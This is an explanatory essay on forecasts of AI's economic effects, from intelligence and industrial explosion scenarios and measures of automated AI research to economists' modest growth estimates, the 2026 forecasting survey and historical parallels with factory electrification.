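Faster research does not by itself produce more steel, houses or power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat rapid growth in physical production as a separate stage, which they call an industrial explosion. Machines have replaced much human labour in manufacturing, but people still have to build, repair and supervise them. Adding machines without adding workers therefore brings smaller and smaller gains.

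That limit would disappear if AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled physical work. Robots could then mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power plants that the new robots need. They could also make more chips to run the AI that controls them. This industrial base could keep doubling without more human workers.

In 2025, the authors judged general-purpose robots about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person". They expect better AI to solve the problem of controlling the robots and mass production to lower their cost. They cite solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a price cut of about 27% for each doubling of capacity. They expect this stage to start fairly gradually because people would still have to build the first capable robots.

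Natural resources leave a lot of room for growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts with solar collectors would supply a hundred times what they use now. The authors estimate, based on how long it takes to make factories and robots today, that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. They also suggest that doubling in days or weeks may be possible, because living things reproduce that fast. This would match Hanson's most extreme growth mode, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the slower rates. Bacteria assemble themselves from nutrients already around them, whereas a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. The authors say nobody can be sure how fast output would grow at its peak.

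### How much research AI does now

Whether any of this has begun depends partly on what AI systems can do without help. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. Testers record how long skilled people need for a set of computer tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In early 2025, time horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that if the trend continued, AI could do many month-long tasks within three to six years. Ord describes the growth since then as exponential or perhaps faster.

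The longest tasks in METR's set take a person about 16 hours, and METR says it cannot estimate time horizons beyond that. Ord also argues that, even with longer tasks, the time horizon would behave somewhat like an engineer's "mean time between failures". It could rise to infinity just because a model stopped making mistakes on routine professional work, though the model might still be unable to learn from a few examples, keep learning on the job or have an original idea. Research needs these abilities, so a long time horizon is weaker evidence about automated research than about automated office work.

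Figures closer to research come mostly from the developers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collected several, including some from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates, in a METR survey published in May 2026 |
| Productivity gain from Claude among Anthropic's staff | About 4 times | Staff estimates, published by Anthropic in April 2026 |
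| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic's own figure |
| AI research decisions on which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models from 2025 | Anthropic's own assessment |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to AI for internal coding | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI's own figure, July 2026 |

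Every figure in the table is self-reported in some way. METR is independent of the developers, but its survey relied on workers' impressions. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. An earlier METR study measured the work of experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI made them less productive. That result may no longer hold because newer models are much stronger, but it is a reason to measure productivity as well as collect opinions.

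Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an AI system can write more code than a problem needs. OpenAI's figure is more informative in one way, because it reflects what the company chose to do with scarce chips. But the share has risen 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI has rapidly changed how it works, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research goes.

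Tests of specific research skills suggest that AI speeds up some parts of research a great deal and others hardly at all. According to the developers' published reports, recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where the aim is to improve a clear numerical score, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

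Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without further growth in staff or chips. Their test multiplies the strengths of three links, one of which is the return to research (r in the notation above). They set r at one because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and chips that go into research.

The second link is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI ability, measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third link, the effect of ability on research effort, is the hardest to measure. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

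The best available comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive between the two releases, each point raised productivity by about 9%. This is below the threshold of 15% a point, which would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive. The paper concludes that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining.

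The result depends heavily on the inputs. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the highest estimate and the other numbers unchanged, the return to research would be about two and the threshold would drop to around 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. The paper suggests that the effect of each point is growing.

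Other errors probably push the other way. Staff may have overstated their gains, and even a true fourfold gain in their productivity would raise total research effort by less than that, because research also uses a great deal of computing power. By one estimate, salaries accounted for only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. So the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is a reasonable best guess, but moderate changes in the data could overturn it. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI assistance, as the paper recommends.

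*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold for self-improvement as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above one, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. The overall pace of progress would not show whether the number has passed one. Progress can be fast while the number is below one, for example because companies keep buying more chips. The number can also pass one before anybody sees an acceleration, and it need not do so at any particular level of AI ability.

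### Limits of computing power, time and data

AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, rather than to final training runs. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers with the same chips will mostly be waiting for computing power, but the shortage matters much less if they can learn as much from small experiments. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power and got inconclusive results, which is probably the largest gap in the argument.

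MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that abundant thinking would make every experiment more valuable. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results, and could often reuse old data or run simulations. This is a good reply in fields where researchers now run many wasteful experiments, but it is much weaker for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, because better planning can't shorten that period.

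The size of training runs may also limit progress. By one estimate, algorithms for the initial stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Even a very good new algorithm might therefore bring little benefit until someone built a much larger data centre. But researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because companies were expanding and wanted them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well with less of it, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

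Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips, which would restart the loop, though more slowly. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, although investors still fund much of their spending. Politics can interrupt this process. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

Data could run short in a similar way. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Filtering out bad text makes training more efficient, but companies can probably gain from that only once. They may be able to produce other data indefinitely, including practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error. AI systems could help design those tasks, which work best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

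That makes a partial acceleration quite likely. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that process ends up needing no computing power at all, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first at narrow, easily checked work than at everything that matters to the economy. AI could then solve one long-standing mathematical problem after another while messier fields progress slowly.

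The usual equations leave out the time each cycle of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time and adds it as a limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would take over making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. As in Kremer's equation, each doubling would take less time than the last, and speed would be infinite after four years.

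The result depends on the cycles shrinking towards zero length. If every cycle takes the same time, ability can grow by a larger factor in each one, but it cannot become infinite by any given date because only a finite number of cycles fit before then. In practice, rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make advanced chips can take decades. Engineers can shorten most of these cycles, but probably not without limit.

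Ord therefore thinks it more likely that progress would speed up while AI took over research and shortened the cycles, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off as it neared some ceiling. That ceiling might come well before the limits of intelligence itself. This weakens the case for a mathematical singularity of the kind in Kremer's and Roodman's equations, but it is much less reassuring about speed, since a steady rate set by machines could still be far too fast for governments to follow.

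### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

By the summer of 2026, leading AI developers were saying publicly that their technology had reached the point where machines begin to accelerate their own development, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The developers know more about their own systems than outsiders do, but they also have investors to impress. More scientists are now paying attention to the possibility. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

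Forecasters with no stake in the outcome have been more cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) whether growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They answered before the coding gains that companies reported in 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the other extreme. It titled its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

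In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. The superforecasters' much lower figure of 8% is for a different event. Clark's forecast could come true even if r is below one. Each system would then build its successor, but each new model would improve on the last by less.

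## Why most economists forecast smaller effects

Few economists expect AI to cause explosive growth. Most of their published estimates for the coming decade have AI adding between a few hundredths of a percentage point and a little over one percentage point to annual growth. Some argue that AI will profitably automate only a small share of the economy's work. Others accept that it may automate a large share, but think the work that still needs people will limit overall growth.

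### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements across an economy. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in TFP is those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

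He first circulated the calculation in April 2024, with these inputs:

- AI could do or speed up about 20% of the work in the American economy.
- Firms will find AI profitable for about 23% of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work.
- In early experiments, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of costs, so the total saving is about 15.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to less than 0.55% to allow for harder tasks. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) explains that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while many others depend on context and have no objective measure of success. GDP would rise more than TFP, by 1% to 1.5%, partly because firms invest more when they become more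 productive.

The result is only as reliable as its three inputs, and doubling any of them doubles it. The 23% is perhaps the most doubtful, because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system fitted to its own task. Millions of users share the cost of a general language model, so more tasks may be worth automating. If AI could affect 60% of work, firms used it for half of that, and it saved 30% of the cost, the same multiplication would give 9% over ten years.

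Other economists have reached very different answers this way. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which is 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. For comparison, the information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points.

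The formula also gives a one-time gain. Once firms have made the savings, productivity is higher but need not grow faster. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and projects that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 but only 3.7% larger by 2075. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the boost to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

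### What the calculation leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ones. His formula counts only savings on work people already do. A similar calculation for the internet in 1990 would have included cheaper letters and catalogues, but not search engines. His formula also leaves out faster scientific research, on which the most ambitious forecasts depend.

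Acemoglu has always acknowledged this uncertainty. In a commentary for Fortune (2024), he wrote that AI might soon do much more than 4.6% of tasks, or might transform science and lead to many new materials and products, but he thought neither was likely. In a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg 2026), he said the best route to larger gains was AI that lets workers offer things they could not offer before. He pointed to podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He said huge gains from automation alone would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is near.

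By October 2026 he had still not changed the forecast, although he agreed that AI models had improved faster than he expected. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that few applications are easy for firms to adopt, and that most companies using AI have seen no clear rise in productivity. He compares AI with electricity, which only half of factories and homes used in the 1920s. He also says that with dictation software, which he has used since 1997, he still had to reread every email when a version was advertised as 99% accurate, because the remaining 1% could change the meaning. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* quotes him calling the 5% share of tasks "no more than a guesstimate".

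In 2024 his forecast depended heavily on what AI could do. If models can now do more than he expected, it depends mainly on how slowly firms adopt them. Slow adoption may well keep the effects small for ten years, but it is a weaker reason to expect small effects over thirty.

Acemoglu also signed *We Must Act Now*, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. Signing it is consistent with forecasting smaller effects, since the statement says only that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. An economist can think that unlikely within ten years and still want governments to prepare for it and steer the technology.

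### Why the slowest task limits output

Suppose a company builds houses, and each house takes 1,000 hours of design and paperwork and 1,000 hours of construction. With 100,000 hours of labour a year, it completes 50 houses. If AI then does all the design and paperwork at no cost, output at most doubles. The company completes 100 houses a year if every office worker can move to construction, but still only 50 if none can.

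More generally, if AI makes a share s of the work free, output can rise at most to 1/(1 − s) times its old level:

| Share of work that AI makes free | Largest possible output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human labour |

Economists call tasks complements when doing more of one is of little use without more of the other. The houses are an extreme case because nobody can replace bricklaying with extra paperwork. The usual measure of how easily one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in this example. If it is one half, and two kinds of work matter equally, output is:

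Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/Z)

X is the amount of work of the kind AI can do, and Z is the amount only people can do. Both start at one, so output also starts at one. If AI increases X tenfold, output rises by 82%. If AI increases it a hundredfold, output rises by 98%, and even an infinite amount only doubles output. But if the elasticity is one, a hundredfold increase in X raises output tenfold, and output has no ceiling. The bottleneck argument therefore holds only if the elasticity is below one. That seems reasonable for a drug company that still has to run clinical trials, but it is much less certain for the whole economy over several decades, because people can reorganise production around whatever has become cheap.

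### Weak links and the cost disease

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In a 2011 paper he used this idea to help explain why some countries remain poor. A factory with good machines produces little if the electricity fails, the roads are bad or thieves take its materials. Fixing one of these problems does little good while the others remain.

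He applied the same reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), written with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In their model, machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines therefore do more tasks, but the products of those tasks become so cheap that they take up less of total spending. The two effects can cancel out, leaving growth steady even though automation never stops. American firms have been automating work for well over a century, while income per person has grown at about 2% a year. The model fits this record, which is awkward for people who expect automation to make growth accelerate.

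The economist William Baumol described the effect on spending in the 1960s. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to play as it did two hundred years ago. But as other work becomes more productive, musicians could earn more elsewhere, so their pay has to rise too, and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Baumol called this the cost disease. It also affects teaching, nursing and other work where productivity rises slowly.

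The cost disease can slow the growth of the whole economy. Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector where productivity grows by 10% a year, and half to one where it grows by 1%. Average productivity growth is then 5.5%. If the fast sector becomes so cheap that it accounts for only a tenth of spending, the average falls to 1.9%, even though neither sector has slowed down. Karger and colleagues report that Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took such effects into account and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

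### If AI and robots could do every task

But bottlenecks exist only where AI cannot do the work, so they disappear if AI and robots can do all of it (last row of the table). Output would then depend on how fast the economy could build more computers and robots, and these could also do the research that improves them.

Even before that point, each further step of automation raises output by more than the last. Automating the first half of all work can double output. Once AI does 98% of the work, automating one more percentage point can double it again. The model therefore predicts slow growth for a long time, then very fast growth as automation nears completion. Weak links are a good reason to expect a delay, but they don't show that the final effect will be small, and decades of modest growth would not rule out an abrupt change later.

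Some work may never reach the last row. People may want human musicians, priests and judges however capable the machines are. Land and energy would remain scarce, and laws can require a person to approve a decision. But unlike a shortage of electricians, a preference for human musicians would not stop the output of houses, medicines and machines from growing very fast, although spending on human services might come to dominate GDP.

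The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth explodes only if computers and software can readily replace other inputs. If they can, firms use more computing as it gets cheaper, until it produces nearly everything. Well before that happens, economic statistics should show productivity growth accelerating, capital's share of income rising, and computers and software making up a growing share of capital.

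Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth had slowed rather than accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that any singularity would still be many decades away. These tests are better than a forecaster's intuition because anyone can repeat them as new data arrive. But his data end before generative AI, and the tests may give little warning if automation matters most when it is nearly complete.

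In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments over whether AI that can broadly substitute for human labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They found three ways it might. AI workers would restore a feedback loop that population growth once supplied, in which more output leads to more workers, more ideas and then more output. The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI, and judged that most were unlikely to rule out such growth on their own.

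They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. In a later version, they gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human workers. Acemoglu thinks AI that capable is far off, so their conditional estimate conflicts with his forecast much less than it appears to.

### The 2026 survey

Karger and colleagues tried to find out whether forecasters disagree about AI itself or about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents were paid and spent about eight hours on the questions on average. Few of the people invited took part, and only two of the economists came from the group selected for being well known. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for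 experience and region but could not correct for every difference between participants and other economists.

The survey described three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

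On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. The "expected" forecast takes every scenario into account. Participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, and the wealth share is the share of national wealth that the richest tenth of households own.

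| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, expected | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth a year, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 80% interval for growth, rapid scenario | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Participation, expected | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Participation, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
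| Wealth share, expected | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Wealth share, rapid scenario | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median comes near growth of 30% a year. The economists' figure of 3.5% is below the roughly 4% the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. Growth at 3.5% would still make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than under their expected forecast.

The forecasts for labour force participation are more dramatic. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and has not been below 60% for a full year since the 1960s. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expect it to be 4.2 points lower in 2050 after rapid AI progress than after slow progress, which would mean about 11 million fewer people in the labour force at today's population. Their 80% interval runs from 45.5% to 61%. Pooling all the economists'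 answers gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%.

The richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of American wealth in 2023. Their share was last 80% in 1939. Economists also expect labour's share of output to fall from 55% to 50% by 2050, or to 45% in the rapid scenario. Nordhaus tests for a fall like this, but even a 45% share would still be far from an economy in which machines earn nearly all the income.

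Growth of 2.5% a year would make the economy about 85% larger over 25 years, but the median economist expects the typical household's income to rise only 16%, from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050. Population growth explains some of the gap. The rest implies that most of the gains will go to richer households, unless respondents didn't check that their two forecasts were consistent.

### Why the same people expect rapid AI progress and ordinary growth

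Economists give moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, yet they expect growth barely above the 2.4% of recent years. Their median forecasts for growth up to 2030 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The average, weighted by the chance of each scenario, is about 2.5%. It is so close to the recent rate partly because economists consider rapid progress unlikely and think it would raise growth by less than a percentage point.

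Timing also limits the 2030 figure, which is average growth from 2025 to 2029. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, and even extraordinary systems could not add much to growth in the years before they existed.

The economists' forecast of "ordinary" growth, 2.5%, is also more optimistic than it sounds. The two official or international forecasts for the late 2040s in the paper's comparison are only 1.3% and 1.6%, because the population is ageing and immigration is falling. The economists' forecast is about a percentage point higher, and AI is probably a large part of the reason.

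In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned the delay between a new technology and its effect on productivity, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They expect people to use generative AI in only about 10% of working hours in 2030, rising to 40% in 2050. They also pointed to trade wars, climate change, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

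Delays can explain modest growth in 2030 much better than growth of 3.5% in 2050. By then, AI in the rapid scenario would have been better than people at most tasks, at no greater cost, for twenty years. An economist who still expects 3.5% growth has to believe that the remaining tasks are severe bottlenecks, that governments will restrict AI, or that unrest and people leaving work will cancel much of the gain. All of these are possible, but the example of electricity is not enough to support them. The survey may also have encouraged cautious forecasts by prominently displaying past growth figures next to the questions.

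The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about the effects within a given scenario accounts for 16% of the variance in forecasts of growth up to 2030, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts, which supports the conclusion.

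Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the dispute is about AI, and O'Neill and colleagues note that low published forecasts consider only recent models such as GPT-4. This seems to contradict the survey, but they were comparing forecasts that assume very different technologies, while the survey asked everyone about the same three. The survey's most advanced scenario also refers to "most" tasks, and in the weak-links model, doing all tasks rather than most makes an enormous difference to growth. Two economists could therefore give the same answer about the scenario but reasonably disagree about growth, because one pictures AI doing 80% of all work and the other 99%.

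The survey also asked about six policies:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for two years to retrain displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| A "Manhattan Project" that spends 0.4% of GDP a year on AI | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| A universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% |
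| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The two groups make fairly similar forecasts, so these differences come mostly from how they judge the policies. Economists thought a job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy, yet they liked it least. They expected a basic income to lower participation by two points and disliked the 15% sales tax that would pay for it. Nobody was asked which policies they would want if rapid progress happened, so the answers are a poor guide to what economists would recommend in that case.

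### How Cowen can expect both disruption and modest growth

Cowen's view is close to that of the surveyed economists. In April 2024, he said that a TFP gain of 0.71 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate, seemed plausible. In 2025, he guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, about seven times Acemoglu's figure for TFP.

His reasons in 2025 were mostly versions of Baumol's and Jones's. Government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up a large part of the American economy and are slow to adopt new methods. As AI makes other sectors more productive, these slow ones become a larger share of the economy. He also expects delays from regulation, which is a weak link. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines will depend on how fast regulators can approve them.

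None of this rules out the upheaval Cowen predicted in 2023, because GDP is a poor measure of upheaval. Average incomes in Europe hardly grew in the two centuries after Gutenberg, despite the upheaval that Cowen traces to the printing press, his favourite comparison for AI. AI could likewise change who holds power, which skills earn respect and what people believe without raising growth by more than half a percentage point. The crisis over human identity that Cowen and Balwit foresee could also happen without explosive economic growth.

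But slower growth makes his optimism harder to defend, because it means smaller economic benefits, and his case for slow growth gives no reason to expect the harms to shrink as much. To keep his conclusion, he has to rely more on benefits that GDP misses, such as longer and healthier lives, or argue that slow change gives people enough time to avoid the worst harms.

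## How fast AI is spreading and what it has changed so far

Economists who think AI will take decades to raise productivity often point to electricity. American factories could buy electric motors long before they gained much from them, and historians know a good deal about why. People have now used generative AI long enough to check whether it is following the same path.

### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

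Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 electricity showed little sign of making business more efficient. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists could not understand why microelectronics had done so little for productivity. In a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, he noted that people in 1900 were living about as long after the first power stations as his readers were after the first microprocessors.

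A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. Belts carried its power to the machines, which all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on many floors around the engine, according to HNN, a history website. When owners first bought electric motors, they often added them to this arrangement. Each motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines.

The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster, and they could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant. But replacing a factory that still worked was rarely profitable, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to this. Electricity also did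 not become much cheaper until after about 1914, when regional utilities built large power stations and longer lines.

Electricity then spread quickly, from just over half of factory power in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and changes in the labor market together. The First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, so wages rose steeply, and employers chose their workers more carefully and kept them longer.

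This history shows that a long delay can end abruptly, though people usually cite it to show that AI will take time. An economist studying factory productivity in 1915 would have found slow growth and no sign that it was about to speed up, yet within a few years it was growing more than five times as fast. Weak productivity figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting what AI will do in ten years, even though they are good evidence of what it has done so far.

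### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread in much the same way. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path from invention to effect into stages. The table gives Narayanan's example of each stage alongside its closest counterpart in the history of factories.

| Stage | Example from AI | Counterpart in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | The dynamo |
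| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Motors that a factory could buy |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Motors turning the old shafts |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | New buildings with a motor for each machine |

A different factor limits the speed of each stage. Researchers can sometimes improve a method quickly, but a product also has to be reliable, as Acemoglu found with his dictation software. Narayanan stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Early adopters then have to learn what the product is good for. Adaptation is usually the slowest stage because organisations have to change how they work.

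In their May 2025 post *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there is no threshold of ability beyond which AI's effects become sudden. This conflicts with the weak-links model, in which automating the last few tasks raises output enormously, unless firms would automate those tasks so slowly that the gain would arrive gradually.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI resembles past technologies. The reasoning is sound, because slow early adoption is weak evidence of what a technology can eventually do. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about speed depends only on people and organisations remaining the slowest part of the process, not on AI resembling electricity in every way.

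There are two reasons to doubt that they will. First, people can use generative AI on phones and computers they already own, whereas an electric factory needed motors, wiring and eventually a new building. A developer can also give every user of an online service a better model on the same day. Second, unlike a dynamo, AI might do some of the work of adaptation itself. An AI agent that can write software could connect a company's old databases to a new system, test the result and write the staff manual. If AI can do this kind of work well, better models will shorten the later stages too.

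AI has reached users much faster than electric motors reached factories. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 that found close to half of American workers used it. Electricity didn't supply half of factory power until almost forty years after the first power stations.

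These numbers measure different things, though. The factory figure is half of the power that drove the machines, whereas the figures for AI users include workers who only occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email. Generative AI's share of working hours, at most 3.5% in August 2024, would be a fairer comparison. The user figures show that early adoption was fast, but not how far firms have adapted.

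### More code, but little more software in use

Software is the best place to look for adaptation, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. In 2026, over 70% of them reported using it every day. Their work also leaves detailed records, so economists can follow it from the first line of code to the finished product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main code. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

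The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes across the company could have caused some of that increase, so the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level at the level of AI use in April 2026.

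Even that estimate is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and either gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as something that would have happened without AI. They may be right, but developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the study can't determine the exact size of the gain.

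The timing of the gains fits the idea that adaptation takes time. Output barely changed when the company announced its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising with use. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

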